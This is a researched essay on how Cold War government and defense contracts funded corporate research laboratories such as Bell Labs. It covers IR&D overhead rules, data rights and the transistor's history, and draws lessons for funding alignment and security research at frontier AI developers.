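# Government and defense contracts as sponsors of corporate research laboratories

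## What does it mean for a government to sponsor a company's research laboratory?

During the Cold War, the United States government paid for a large part of the research done inside American companies. Its money supported work at Bell Telephone Laboratories (AT&T's research arm), the electronics manufacturer RCA, the computer maker IBM and many smaller firms. For about ten years, it covered more than half of the research and development (R&D) done by industry. The armed services, the main customer, wanted radar, missiles, computers and their components, and often had to pay for the research before anyone could build the equipment.

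A company normally pays for research out of its commercial margin, the money left from sales after costs. When competition shrinks that margin, or when managers and shareholders want it for something else, research without an early return is easy to cut. Can a government customer pay for research that the market does not reward?

The question now arises for frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that train the most capable general AI models. These companies do alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and checking that they do) and security research (protecting models from theft, tampering and misuse). Customers have some reason to pay for both, but many people who would benefit never buy anything from the developer, so sales alone may support less of this work than the public would want.

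### Contracts and grants

Under an R&D contract, a government buys specified research or development work from a company. The government pays mostly for effort, and neither side knows at signing whether the effort will succeed. The armed services began to support transistor research at Bell Labs after the laboratory invented the device in late 1947 (Mowery, 2011, *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*).

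Under a production contract, a government buys finished goods or services, often from the firm that developed them. The prospect of such a contract can lead a company to do research that the government never ordered. Texas Instruments received little military money for the work behind its 1958 integrated circuit, but the military bought the circuits in large numbers once they were available. Mowery compares the prospect of those orders to a prize attractive enough for the company to invest its own funds.

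A grant is public money for research that the recipient proposes, and the recipient owes the funder no product. For example, the economists Gross and Sampat (2020) acknowledge National Science Foundation Grant No. 1951470 in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, their history of wartime research contracting.

Research and production are hard to separate in practice. By 1953 the Department of Defense was paying for pilot transistor production lines at AT&T, General Electric, Raytheon, Sylvania and RCA. These lines made transistors, but their purpose was to learn how to make them in volume, which took a good deal of trial and error.

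Sponsoring a company differs from funding a university or a government laboratory. In its own laboratory, the government employs the researchers and can assign them tasks. A university trains students and expects to publish, so a sponsor pays for some of that work along with the results. A company has owners, competitors and products. Its staff may work on a public contract one year and the company's own products the next, and it can use the results in its own factory. Public money may add to the company's own research spending or replace it.

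Kelly (1955), in *The University in National Defense*, reported that industry received 51% of military R&D spending, government establishments 37% and universities 12%. The total, including atomic energy, was about $1.9 billion a year. Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, thought that the creative part of the work belonged in industry and the universities. He argued that military laboratories could not keep enough gifted scientists because of civil service rules, pay and military administration.

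Kelly was not a neutral judge, since his own laboratory did military work, but the government's own reviewers reached a similar conclusion. Lofgren (2021), in *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*, writes that a 1962 report by the budget director David Bell recommended that the government continue to rely heavily on private contractors, provided that it kept enough competence in-house. When Kennedy (1962) sent the report to Congress, he asked it to reform federal pay so that the government could apply science effectively to its own programs.

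### How contracting became normal

Before the Second World War, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. Foundations and industry paid for most academic research, and academics were, if anything, averse to public money. Gross and Sampat (2020) report in *America, Jump-started* that academics worried it would distort the direction of their work and restrict their freedom.

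In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush and a few allies, including Bell Labs president Frank Jewett, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a National Defense Research Committee. At its first meeting, in July, the committee decided to contract research out instead of doing it itself. A year later Roosevelt placed the committee inside a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also took on medical research and more of the development work. Between 1940 and 1945 it signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in recent dollars. At the height of the war the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight U.S. patents.

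Gross and Sampat credit OSRD with inventing the federal R&D contract. The contract had to be specific enough to keep the contractor working on the military's problem but loose enough to let it explore. OSRD in effect bought research services rather than a set output, and amended the contract as the war changed. It reimbursed contractors' indirect costs on nominally "no gain, no loss" terms, an early form of the overhead payments that later became so important to company laboratories. The agency also wrote patent terms into its contracts so that a contractor's rights could not delay the use of a new device.

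Bush did not expect this to last. His 1945 report to President Truman, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, proposed a peacetime alternative to ordering research from companies. *Celebrating NSF's 70th Birthday* (Córdova, 2023) quotes the report's view that the government could best promote industrial research by supporting basic research and helping to develop talent. *The Connected Science Model for Innovation* (Bonvillian, 2019) attributes the change to Bush's expectation of peace and of deep cuts in government science, and probably also to wariness of a permanent alliance between science and the military.

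OSRD closed, and military R&D spending fell from $1.5 billion a year to $0.8 billion in the demobilization of 1946, by Kelly's figures. Truman vetoed the first bill for a National Science Foundation because it would have put appointments beyond the president's control, and the foundation was not created until 1950. In the meantime, new agencies multiplied. The Korean War then brought a large expansion of military research. The government considered reviving a civilian body like OSRD, but instead the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission contracted directly with universities and companies. Contracting had begun as an emergency method and was now routine.

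### Who paid, and where the work took place

Two different measures show the scale of government sponsorship. One is each sector's share of the nation's R&D funding, wherever the work took place. The percentages below come from the spending data in the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026).

| Year | Paid for by the federal government | Paid for by business |
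|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 63% | 35% |
| 1964 | 67% | 31% |
| 1980 | 47% | 49% |
| 2023 | 19% | 75% |

In 1980 business funding passed federal funding for the first time since the series began in 1953. According to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's Research and Development?* (2026), defense's share of federal funding fell from about 85% in the late 1950s to about 49% recently, largely because civilian funding grew, especially for biomedical research.

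The federal share of R&D funding fell mostly because business funding grew much faster. Between 1964 and 2023, business R&D funding grew roughly sixteenfold after inflation, while federal funding rose by about 80%. Federal funding did shrink relative to the economy, from 1.86% of gross domestic product in 1964 to 0.63% in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that surveys this spending.

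The other figure, the federal share of the R&D that companies performed, matters more for corporate laboratories. It peaked in 1959, when the federal government paid for $5.2 billion of the $9.2 billion total, or 57%, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. The share stayed above half from 1957 to 1966, then fell to just under 30% by 1980 and about 5% in 2023.

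In constant dollars, federal money for R&D inside companies was about 40% lower in 2023 than in 1964, although the total federal R&D budget had grown. The government now spends more on its own laboratories and research centers, and more on universities, than on research in companies.

These numbers are based on what companies report, and agencies' own records can give a larger figure. The National Science Board lists about $67 billion that five agencies committed to R&D by businesses in 2023, including $50 billion from the Department of Defense. That total would put the federal share at about 9%. The company-reported numbers also leave out federally funded research centers that companies run for the government, which NCSES counts separately.

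The 57% figure for 1959 covers a great deal of engineering and only a modest amount of the open-ended science for which people remember Bell Labs. About two-thirds of American R&D is experimental development, meaning work on new or improved products and processes, and the proportion was similar in the 1950s. Mowery notes that development has historically dominated the defense R&D budget. Federal support also varied by industry. In the late 1950s, federally supported work made up nearly a quarter of R&D in the semiconductor industry, well below the average for all companies.

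Still, the government's share has fallen so much that no correction to the data would erase the change. In 1959 the government paid for most industrial research and could shift the whole field by changing its own budget. In 2023 American businesses spent $65 billion on AI R&D, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), nearly twice what companies reported receiving from the government for R&D in all fields combined. A public sponsor that wanted similar influence today would have to concentrate its money on a few laboratories, or on topics where companies spend little.

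### Three tests of independence

A laboratory can take public money and remain as dependent on the market as before. Whether its research becomes independent depends on whether the money continues when the company's profits fall, whether someone chose the topic for reasons other than its commercial value, and whether the researchers can publish results that the company or the sponsor would rather not see.

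A government contract can keep a research team funded through a year of poor sales. The government's reasons for buying research on missile guidance, for example, have little to do with how many telephones or television sets the contractor sold that year. A contract that requires the company to match the public money offers less protection, because the company's share has to come out of its profits from those sales.

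Federal funding for R&D inside companies did not depend on their profits, but it was not steady. In real terms, it fell by about 40% between 1966 and 1975 and by about 60% between 1987 and 2002, based on NCSES's tables. During the second decline, companies doubled their own R&D spending. Federal funding evidently followed its own cycle, so a laboratory that relied on it faced the risk that the military would withdraw its money instead of the risk of a poor market.

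Cold War contracts could free the choice of research topic from commercial motives. Kelly observed that the government would support a promising military technology at levels far beyond what would be sound for industry in a normal peacetime economy. One of his examples was titanium, whose value in military aircraft justified huge spending on its metallurgy. He expected civilian users to get the metal many years sooner as a result. But government sponsors had their own purposes, so researchers could still have little say in their topics. OSRD took its priorities from military problems, with advice from the armed services, whereas at the National Science Foundation scientists propose most of the projects.

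Production contracts are weaker on this point. Texas Instruments spent its own money on the integrated circuit because it expected to sell the product, and military buyers count as a market. Commercial motives can also lead to basic research. Kelly began Bell Labs' program in solid-state physics in the 1930s, without a military contract, partly because AT&T needed something better than the repeaters and relays in its long-distance network. The test matters most for research that would not lead to an order from any buyer, public or private.

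Publication is the hardest of the three to judge from the record, because suppressed results leave few traces. A sponsor's power might extend beyond the work it directly funds. The Department of Defense had not directly funded the invention of the transistor, but managers at Bell Labs still feared that the military would classify it and restrict its civilian use. In June 1948 they demonstrated it privately to senior military researchers, partly to find out whether it would. The military made no such demand, and it later helped spread the technology. In 1951 Bell Labs held a symposium on the transistor for about 300 people from industry, the armed services and universities, and the military distributed 3,000 copies of the proceedings at public expense.

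This is a good outcome but not a severe test, because neither the armed services nor AT&T had much to lose from publication. The services wanted more suppliers of transistors, and AT&T, facing an antitrust suit, had its own reasons to share what it knew. A more severe test would be a case in which contract research found that a company's product, or a weapon its sponsor had already paid for, did not work as promised. The equivalent in alignment research would be a finding that a model already on sale or in government use behaves in ways its developer cannot correct.

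## How does contract money become research that the company directs?

Most of the government money in a company's laboratory pays for work that an official has specified. A smaller amount pays for research that the company chooses itself, because US rules let a contractor treat such research as overhead and charge the government a share of the cost. That share depends on how much government work the company does, and some types of contract don't cover any of it.

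### Research the government specifies

Under an R&D contract, the agency sets the objectives and the company charges its costs to the contract. Such contracts are the Department of Defense's main way of getting new technology from outside, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Science and Technology* (2020). Federal agencies committed $73.6 billion to R&D contracts in fiscal year 2024, compared with $53.2 billion to grants, according to *Federal obligations for extramural R&D and R&D plant* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Businesses receive an especially large share of the money for later-stage work. That year they received $56.9 billion of the $94.7 billion that agencies committed to experimental development, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for experimental development, by agency and performer*.

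Agencies often use cost-reimbursement contracts for uncertain research because neither they nor the company can price it accurately. These contracts repay the company's allowed costs and usually add a fee. Some costs are direct, such as the labor and materials for one contract. Others are indirect, such as the company's lawyers, accountants and personnel office, which support the whole business, so each contract bears part of their cost. Every year the company certifies what it spent, and government auditors look for items that the rules do not allow. The Defense Contract Audit Agency reviewed about $256 billion of certified costs in fiscal 2024 and questioned about $760 million, according to its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025).

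A cost-reimbursement contract has a spending limit. *Cost Reimbursement Contracting* (2024), a training course by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, teaches contractors to warn the government well before they reach it. A company that reaches the limit may stop work, and if it continues without new funding, it cannot recover the excess. Many continue anyway, sometimes because an official has promised more money. The contract therefore protects the company against failed research only up to the spending limit.

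The fee is profit, and the company can spend it on its own research. But shareholders have the same claim on this profit as on any other, so the fee gives a laboratory little protection. A company also cannot raise its fee by spending more, because the government forbids fees set as a percentage of the work's final cost. DCAA reports a $70 million recovery in a case that partly concerned a subcontract with such a fee.

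### Equipment and plant

An agency can also pay for facilities and major equipment, as the Department of Defense did with the pilot transistor lines of 1953. In fiscal 2024, contracts for this "R&D plant" came to about $850 million by NCSES's count, or little more than 1% of what agencies spent on R&D contracts.

Perhaps more often, the government lends a contractor equipment it already owns, but it has had trouble keeping track of this property. When DCAA checked the equipment for 30 contracts at 93 sites, it found the records were 70% accurate. In fiscal 2025, DCAA auditors reviewed records for more than $10 billion of property, Reynolds writes in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*.

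An expensive instrument can make a line of research possible for years, but the company still needs money for salaries. As long as the government owns the instrument, the company also needs the government's permission to use it for other work.

### Research as overhead

Independent research and development (IR&D) is research that a contractor chooses for itself and partly charges to the government as overhead on its contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main body of US procurement rules, governs these charges. In the edition effective March 13, 2026, *31.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* limits IR&D to basic research, applied research, development, and studies of possible new systems, and excludes work that a grant sponsors or a contract requires. A company may charge IR&D to its government contracts as an indirect cost if the amount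 is reasonable and each contract bears only its fair share.

The same rule covers the cost of preparing bids, including bids to private customers. This cost goes into the same overhead as research, so a company that wants to keep its rates competitive may cut one to pay for the other. Gansler and Lucyshyn (2015), in *Independent Research and Development (IR&D)*, suggest that this happened when the Department of Defense began making companies bid twice, once for a parent contract and again for each order under it.

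Companies and the government have long litigated the line between required and independent work. In 1997 Mitsubishi Heavy Industries ordered a rocket motor from the American manufacturer ATK Thiokol, which had to develop a modified version. ATK funded the development itself and charged it as independent research and development (IR&D), so the US government paid part of the cost through its contracts. The government objected that the Japanese order had implicitly required the work. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled for ATK, holding that only work a contract explicitly demands falls outside IR&D.

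### A worked example

Suppose a firm spends $10 million in a year on research it chooses itself. Its other work costs $200 million, of which $120 million is for the government, all under contracts that repay costs. The firm spreads the research cost evenly over this work, adding five cents to each dollar. The government then pays $6 million of the research cost, and the firm has to earn the other $4 million from private customers.

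| Government work | Private work | Government share of cost base | Government bears | Firm must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 million | $80 million | 60% | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| $60 million | $140 million | 30% | $3.0 million | $7.0 million |
| $60 million | $80 million | 43% | $4.3 million | $5.7 million |

If government work falls by half and private work makes up the difference, the government's share drops to 30% and it pays $3 million of the research cost. If private work does not grow, the government's share is 43% of a smaller total, and the firm must find $5.7 million from its private business instead of $4 million. The government's contribution changes with the volume of contract work, even though the research stays the same.

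Actual figures fit this arithmetic well. The *Summary of DoD Independent Research and Development and Bid Proposal Costs* reports that the major defense contractors spent $5.57 billion on IR&D in 2013, of which $4.73 billion was allowable. The Department of Defense's contracts bore $3.14 billion, or 66% of the allowable amount, compared with the department's 69% share of the contractors' sales.

The arrangement also changes how much a firm saves by cutting research. At a 60% government share, canceling a $1 million project saves the firm only $400,000, because it no longer recovers the other $600,000 from the government. At a 30% share, it saves $700,000. A company that loses government orders therefore has more reason to cut its research when it has less money to pay for it.

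Firms recover somewhat less than the simple percentages suggest. According to the National Law Review, expenses that the government refuses to pay still count in the cost base and are assigned a share of the overhead. Research from earlier years is usually not recoverable either. An exception covers a firm that developed a specific product at its own risk and expected to earn the money back from sales, but only if the firm had no government business at the time or had not charged the government for its research in other ways. A newcomer that did its main research before winning its first contract may recover little of what it spent.

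The type of contract matters as much as the volume. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays its share of the actual cost of the research. A fixed-price contract can also include a share if the two sides base the price on estimated costs. Large contractors agree in advance with the government on overhead rates that include their planned IR&D, and use those rates in their proposals. Once a fixed-price contract is signed, the price stays the same whatever the contractor spends on research. A price set by competition or the commercial market includes no separate allowance for research.

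### Ceilings and the test of relevance

The idea dates from the 1930s, when the government capped profits on military ships and aircraft at 10% of the contract price but let manufacturers include some research costs in that price. After the Second World War, it paid for general research only where a contract provided for it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the government to reconsider this restriction.

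From the 1960s to the late 1980s, the Department of Defense negotiated a ceiling with each contractor, which depended on the contractor's defense sales and spending. The department paid its share of research spending up to the ceiling, and the firm paid everything above it. If the firm in the example had a ceiling of $8 million, the government would have paid $4.8 million and the firm would have paid for the last $2 million alone. Canceling a $1 million project would then have saved the firm the full $1 million. Some critics therefore regarded the ceiling as a lump-sum grant that gave firms already above it no reason to do more research.

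As part of the negotiations, contractors presented their research to officials from the three armed services in technical reviews. A former Pentagon official told Gansler and Lucyshyn that the officials got to know the research well and the companies learned which projects interested the military. But the reviews took a great deal of time, and they seem to have influenced what companies chose to study, since companies had to defend their research programs to their main customer every year.

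A 1991 law ended this system. The recoverable amount rose in steps, and from 1996 contractors could recover the full government share of their IR&D. GAO's *IR&D/B&P Cost Principle Revisions* (1992) warned that costs might rise sharply. GAO also thought the change would help stop contractors from misclassifying costs, which a ceiling gives them a reason to do.

The test of relevance loosened at about the same time. Before August 1991, a project needed "a potential relationship to military function or operation", but afterwards it only had to be of "potential interest" to the Department of Defense (DoD). In 2016 Congress gave this judgment to the contractor's chief executive, who now determines how much of the research will advance the department's needs. DoD amended its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* to match in 2023.

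The current rule, *231.205-18 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs*, sets the department's payment at the lower of two amounts. The first is its contracts' share of all the IR&D, which is $6 million in the first row of the table if all of the government work is for defense. The second is the total that the chief executive has found useful to defense. If that total is $4 million, the department pays $4 million. If it is $6 million or more, the department pays $6 million, and the firm can spend the other $4 million on research with no military use without reducing the payment.

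Contractors that charge the department more than $11 million a year in IR&D and bid costs must also list their projects in a government database. Attempts to require more have failed. In 2015 the department considered requiring a military sponsor for each project before it began. One industry representative objected that this "kind of takes the 'I' out of IR&D," and the defense secretary dropped the idea. A milder 2016 rule required contractors to discuss each project with an official before starting it. The Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2017) argued that a further proposal would discourage companies from investing. The department removed the 2016 rule in 2018.

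Government reimbursement of IR&D has grown. Companies spent $3.8 billion on IR&D with potential military relevance in 1989, and the government reimbursed $1.8 billion of it, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Weapons Laboratories*. By 2020 GAO put the Department of Defense's reimbursements at $4 billion to $5 billion a year. These reimbursements grew by about 12% a year between 2014 and 2018, while the department's own science and technology budget grew by about 5%.

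In fiscal 2023, the latest year with an available total, contractors reported $7.87 billion of allowable IR&D and $4.11 billion of allowable bid costs to DCAA. These figures exclude contractors that did not itemize such costs and include the share paid by other customers. If the Department of Defense bore two-thirds of the IR&D costs, as it did in 2013, it paid a little over $5 billion. It committed about $456 billion to contracts in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *DCAA-Incurred Cost Audits* (2025), so roughly one contract dollar in ninety would have gone to research that companies chose themselves.

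### Who may use the results

Data rights are the contract terms that determine who may use, share or publish the results of funded work. In defense contracts, they depend mainly on who paid for the development.

If the government paid for all of the work, it has unlimited rights and can give the technical data to anyone, including the company's competitors. If both sides paid, the government can share the data with other companies, but only for government purposes. If the company paid for all of the work, the government has limited rights. It can use the data internally but can rarely share them with outsiders, except for emergency repairs or with certain support contractors.

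IR&D counts as private expense, even though the government may have paid more than half of the cost. The company therefore keeps the results as well as the choice of topic. It can patent them, build products on them or keep them secret. This helps explain why companies value IR&D more than an equal sum in R&D contracts, and why they worried when a 2011 law seemed to give the government unlimited rights in such work. Congress restored the earlier wording the following year. Even so, Gansler and Lucyshyn report that some firms preferred to fund research entirely themselves to be sure of keeping control.

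### Is IR&D an unaccountable subsidy?

The main criticism is that taxpayers spend billions on research that no public official has chosen or evaluated. GAO examined all 2,242 projects that contractors reported as completed in 2018 and found that 38% matched one of the Defense Department's ten modernization priorities. The department could not have produced this figure itself because its database did not record whether a project served a priority. The database also did not record a project's full cost or whether it aimed at a breakthrough or a small improvement.

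GAO counted projects, not dollars, because the cost data were too unreliable to use. Its finding therefore does not establish that most of the money fails to serve the Pentagon's goals, although the journalists Serbu and Maucione reported it as evidence of that. The priorities also came from a strategy published in January 2018, so companies must have started many of these projects before the list existed. An older GAO survey, *Defense Industrial Base* (1992), did measure spending, relying on reports from 92 contractors. They said that almost half of their spending in 1990, or $2.9 billion, went to technologies that the department considered critical.

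Defenders reply that the program exists to support research that officials have not asked for. Gansler, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon, and Lucyshyn argue that the government often cannot say what it needs until a rough version of the technology exists. A program limited to official priorities would miss such ideas. GAO lists the gallium nitride circuits in Raytheon's latest radars among the products of IR&D. Gansler and Lucyshyn point to a laser that ITT Defense developed to jam missiles aimed at helicopters. ITT lost the competition for the contract, but they argue that the Pentagon still gained from having another design to choose from.

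These examples show that IR&D can produce useful technology, but not that officials would have refused to pay for it. Companies also do not seem to use most of their freedom for unusual ideas. In a sample of projects from 2014 to 2018, GAO found mostly incremental work. Lockheed Martin said in 2005 that about 60% of its internal research budget went to projects that were expected to affect a program within a year.

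The reason is probably that many contractors have only one important customer. They are free to choose their IR&D projects, but they choose work they expect the Department of Defense to buy. *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts* (1988) argues that the government deliberately encourages companies to do defense research at their own expense so that it can see which of them could handle a major contract.

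The Department of Energy has a stricter rule for the contractors that run its laboratories. *970.3102-518 Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* bars them from charging for IR&D but lets them charge for research that the laboratory directs if a contracting officer has approved it. An official can then answer for the spending, but an idea that the official does not understand may never get started.

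### Contracts without an allowance

All of this applies only when the government looks at a company's costs. When it buys software, it often pays a fixed price for a license or a service, much as a private customer would, without considering the seller's research budget. The company may charge enough to cover its research, but that money then comes out of its commercial margin.

An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default across federal agencies, according to SamSearch's *New Executive Order Mandates Fixed-Price Contracts Across Federal Procurement*. R&D contracts are exempt (PRIA, 2026), so an agency that orders research can still reimburse the contractor's costs.

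A change for nontraditional defense contractors in the fiscal 2026 defense law may matter more. These are broadly companies that have not recently held contracts under the government's full cost accounting standards. The Department of Defense could already buy from them under commercial procedures, which leave out cost-based pricing. Redstone GCI's *2026 NDAA Expands the Benefits of Being a Non-Traditional Defense Contractor* explains that the new law makes much of this option a requirement. According to BRG's *New Year, New Rules for Department of War Contractors*, the law exempts these companies from the part of the FAR that contains the IR&D rule, on contracts of any size. Federal News Network's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules* reports that the exemption could reach more than 90% of the department's suppliers.

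This is mostly welcome for a technology company, which avoids cost audits and does not need an accounting system that separates each contract's expenses. But the company also loses a contractor's right to charge part of the cost of its own research to the government.

Other transaction agreements are US awards that are exempt from most standard procurement rules. Congress first authorized NASA to make them in 1958 and later extended that power to the Department of Defense. The department often uses them to buy prototypes from commercial technology firms, and it used them for its 2025 awards to frontier AI developers. The agency and the company negotiate most of the terms from scratch, including payments, audits and data rights. The agency commonly pays when the company reaches a milestone, such as a successful test, rather than reimbursing its costs. If the prototype works, the agency can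 often move to production without a new competition.

Because the terms are negotiable, the two sides could agree to fund research that the company chooses. Without such a clause, the company has no claim to that funding. Auditors also see little of this spending. In fiscal 2024, DCAA examined $557 million connected with these agreements, compared with about $600 billion of contract costs.

An established defense contractor can sometimes get around the gap. Under the FAR rule, when a company contributes its own funds to certain joint research agreements with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the contribution can count as IR&D. The company can then charge part of it to its other government contracts. A company that sells the government only software at commercial prices has no contracts it can charge this way.

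## What did military contracts pay for at Bell Labs?

Military contracts at Bell Labs paid mainly for the development of weapons, radar and submarine detection. They also helped turn the transistor from a laboratory device into a product. Bell Labs was a military contractor throughout the Cold War, but unlike most contractors it also had a large and steady income from the telephone business. AT&T and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, each owned half of the laboratory. AT&T also owned many of the country's local telephone companies, which were regulated monopolies, so telephone customers paid for much of the research through their bills.

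### How much of the work was military

Bell Labs shifted to military work during the Second World War. In Bell Labs' *Bell Laboratories Record* (1944), management told the staff that the change from peacetime to war work had been complete in 1942. Morven's *War*, a New Jersey museum's account of the period, reports that the staff grew from 4,600 to 9,000 and that most of them worked six days a week. WestView News' *Bell Labs the War Years* (2013) reports that nearly all the wartime work at the West Street building in Manhattan was military electronics. This is a local newspaper's description of one site, and most of the staff had moved to Murray Hill, New Jersey, in 1941. But it fits management's statement, and the military share of the whole laboratory's work was probably close to 100% in 1943.

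By 1975 the share was small. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* gives the laboratory's income for that year:

| Source | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Western Electric | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| Telephone operating companies | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |

The government's 7.5% was far below the federal share of R&D in American industry as a whole.

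The government's share of Bell Labs' budget was probably much higher in the 1950s and 1960s, but it is hard to say by how much. In those years the laboratory worked on antiaircraft missiles, missile defense, submarine detection and the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations in the Arctic. Noll (2015), a former Bell Labs engineer, puts research at about 12% of the budget in the 1960s and writes in *Memories* that Western Electric was the main source of money for development. If development made up the other 88% and Western Electric paid for at least half of it, a rough upper limit for the government's share is 44%.

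Even that limit depends on how the laboratory recorded its income. Bell Labs wrote its official history of missile defense for the Army "on behalf of Western Electric", which suggests that Western Electric held the contract and passed the work on. If the accounts listed some of this money as coming from Western Electric, the government's true share was higher than they show, and the 7.5% for 1975 would also be too low. But government work was one of the laboratory's seven technical areas in 1975, each with its own vice president, so the accountants could probably distinguish it from other work.

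Noll counts over 14,000 Bell Labs employees in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981, and The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) has similar totals for the late 1960s and early 1980s. Neither separates military from telephone staff, so the totals are little help in estimating how many jobs military contracts paid for. They also probably leave out the people at Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory that the Bell System managed, because Sandia was a separate corporation.

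### The radar research behind the transistor

Much of what the inventors of the transistor knew about their materials came from wartime work on radar, although the Department of Defense did not directly fund the invention.

AT&T began paying for semiconductor research well before the war. Semiconductors are materials such as silicon and germanium that conduct electricity only under certain conditions. In 1938 Mervin Kelly, then director of research, gave a small group that included the physicist William Shockley unusual freedom to choose which semiconductor problems to work on. Kelly warned his superiors in 1940 that the work would not bring immediate results for the business, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. He thought it might still prove very important.

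According to *The Transistor, Part 2* (2018), the Navy gave Bell Labs a contract in 1938 for a radar to aim guns. The radar was to use a wavelength of about 40 centimeters, much shorter than existing sets used. Vacuum tubes, the standard electronic component of the time, were bad at receiving such short waves. A fine wire pressed against a semiconductor crystal, an older device that hobbyists had used in the first radio sets, worked better.

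The telephone business led Bell Labs to the same device. George Southworth, a radio engineer, was studying microwaves because one microwave channel might carry hundreds of long-distance calls. In the late 1930s he found some old crystals in a secondhand shop in lower Manhattan and showed that they worked far better than tubes with microwaves. His discovery set off a search for the best crystal material, and that search soon served wartime radar. The chemist Russell Ohl tested more than a hundred crystals and chose silicon. Two metallurgists helped him make it steadily purer, and the researchers learned that tiny amounts of selected elements would give it predictable electrical properties. A group at Purdue University did similar work on germanium.

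The government greatly increased its funding for semiconductor research at Bell Labs, universities and other companies during World War II, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor*. The researchers shared their results. In April 1945 many of them met at Bell Labs to discuss germanium crystals, and three months later the laboratory authorized its own work on a solid-state amplifier. John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer quoted in *Invention & Technology*, thought no one could have made a transistor without this wartime work on materials.

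Kelly reorganized the physics department in July 1945 and made solid-state physics its main subject. He expected strong competition, since many other laboratories had worked on semiconductors for radar. Shockley's new group included another theorist, John Bardeen, the experimental physicists Walter Brattain and Gerald Pearson, a physical chemist and a specialist in circuits. Few universities could have put such a team together so easily. Shockley's own design for an amplifier failed. Bardeen worked out that charges were getting trapped at the crystal's surface, and he and Brattain then built a device that used the effect, which they demonstrated in December 1947.

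The Army's Signal Corps continued to pay for semiconductor research at Purdue. Bell Labs regarded the Purdue group as a serious rival. At the private demonstration for the military in June 1948, Shockley asked Harold Zahl of the Signal Corps whether Purdue had already found the same effect. According to the account Mowery cites, Zahl said it had not, though he thought the group was probably only six months away.

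If Zahl was right, a university team on a military contract would have invented the transistor by about the end of 1948 without Bell Labs. This is one official's guess, and his agency was funding that team, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that only a company with a monopoly could have produced the transistor. AT&T paid for the group that invented it first, though public money had paid for part of the knowledge that both groups needed.

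### The 1949 contract and the right to circulate results

In 1949 the armed services signed the Joint Services contract, which paid Bell Labs for transistor work. One clause let the government share the results with other manufacturers and with universities, whether or not Bell Labs would have done so itself. The services expected to use transistors widely, and without this clause they might have had to depend on a single company for them.

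But AT&T was paying for transistor work at the same time, and the two programs were hard to separate. After the transistor's invention, Kelly had set up a development group to learn how to design transistors for the many telephone uses he expected. A purer crystal was as useful in a missile as in a telephone exchange, and engineers who learned how to make one took that knowledge with them when they changed projects. AT&T had a similar problem with its own accounts. Bruce Hannay, the vice president for research, told Physics Today that dividing the cost of basic research among particular pieces of equipment would be very hard. AT&T therefore paid for the research directly.

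The right to circulate a result depended on who had paid for it. A company therefore had a reason to class research as its own if it wanted to keep the results to itself, while a sponsor that wanted to spread them had a reason to claim the work for the contract. At Bell Labs, the uncertainty over who had paid for what seems to have done little harm, since AT&T was facing an antitrust suit and was willing to license the transistor anyway.

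The best-known result was the symposium Bell Labs held in September 1951. Mowery counted 139 people from industry, 121 from the armed services and 41 from universities, so about 40% of the audience was military.

At the symposium, Bell Labs explained what transistors could do but largely left out how to make them. It saved that for a second meeting in 1952, open to companies that had paid a $25,000 licensing fee. There it described its production methods, including a powerful way of purifying germanium that it had kept to itself for almost two years. The proceedings filled two thick volumes, which people at Bell Labs called "the Bible". Much of the advice was soon out of date because it concerned the original transistor, with its delicate wire contacts, which Shockley's sturdier junction transistor was about to replace.

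The results spread quickly, but the most valuable manufacturing knowledge went first to companies that paid AT&T for it. AT&T also charged its early licensees a royalty. The 1956 settlement of the antitrust suit then led AT&T to license its semiconductor patents at nominal rates to any company that wanted them, though it usually asked for access to that company's patents in return. The settlement probably did more than the 1949 clause to make the patents available, because it affected AT&T's whole semiconductor portfolio, while the clause concerned the results of one contract.

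### From a device to a supply

The military contributed most to the transistor after its invention. The early devices were expensive and hard to use, and few civilian customers had a strong reason to buy them. By 1952 Western Electric and a few other companies had made about 90,000 transistors of the original type, and the military bought most of them.

The government also helped pay for production facilities. Western Electric ran one of the pilot lines that the Department of Defense was funding by 1953, and defense money helped build a large Western Electric transistor plant in Pennsylvania. Across the industry, research was at first a fairly small part of the government's semiconductor development contracts, because the military services cared more about learning to manufacture existing transistors. By 1959 research accounted for more than 80% of this spending. Mowery suggests that the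 early money for factories may have encouraged companies to invest too, by persuading them that the government was serious.

Military contracts also paid Bell Labs to find uses for the transistor. The Air Force funded TRADIC, one of the first computers to use transistors, which the laboratory finished in January 1954. AT&T would eventually need transistors in enormous numbers for its telephone exchanges, but it could wait until they were cheap and reliable. The Air Force wanted small, light electronics much sooner and cared less about the price.

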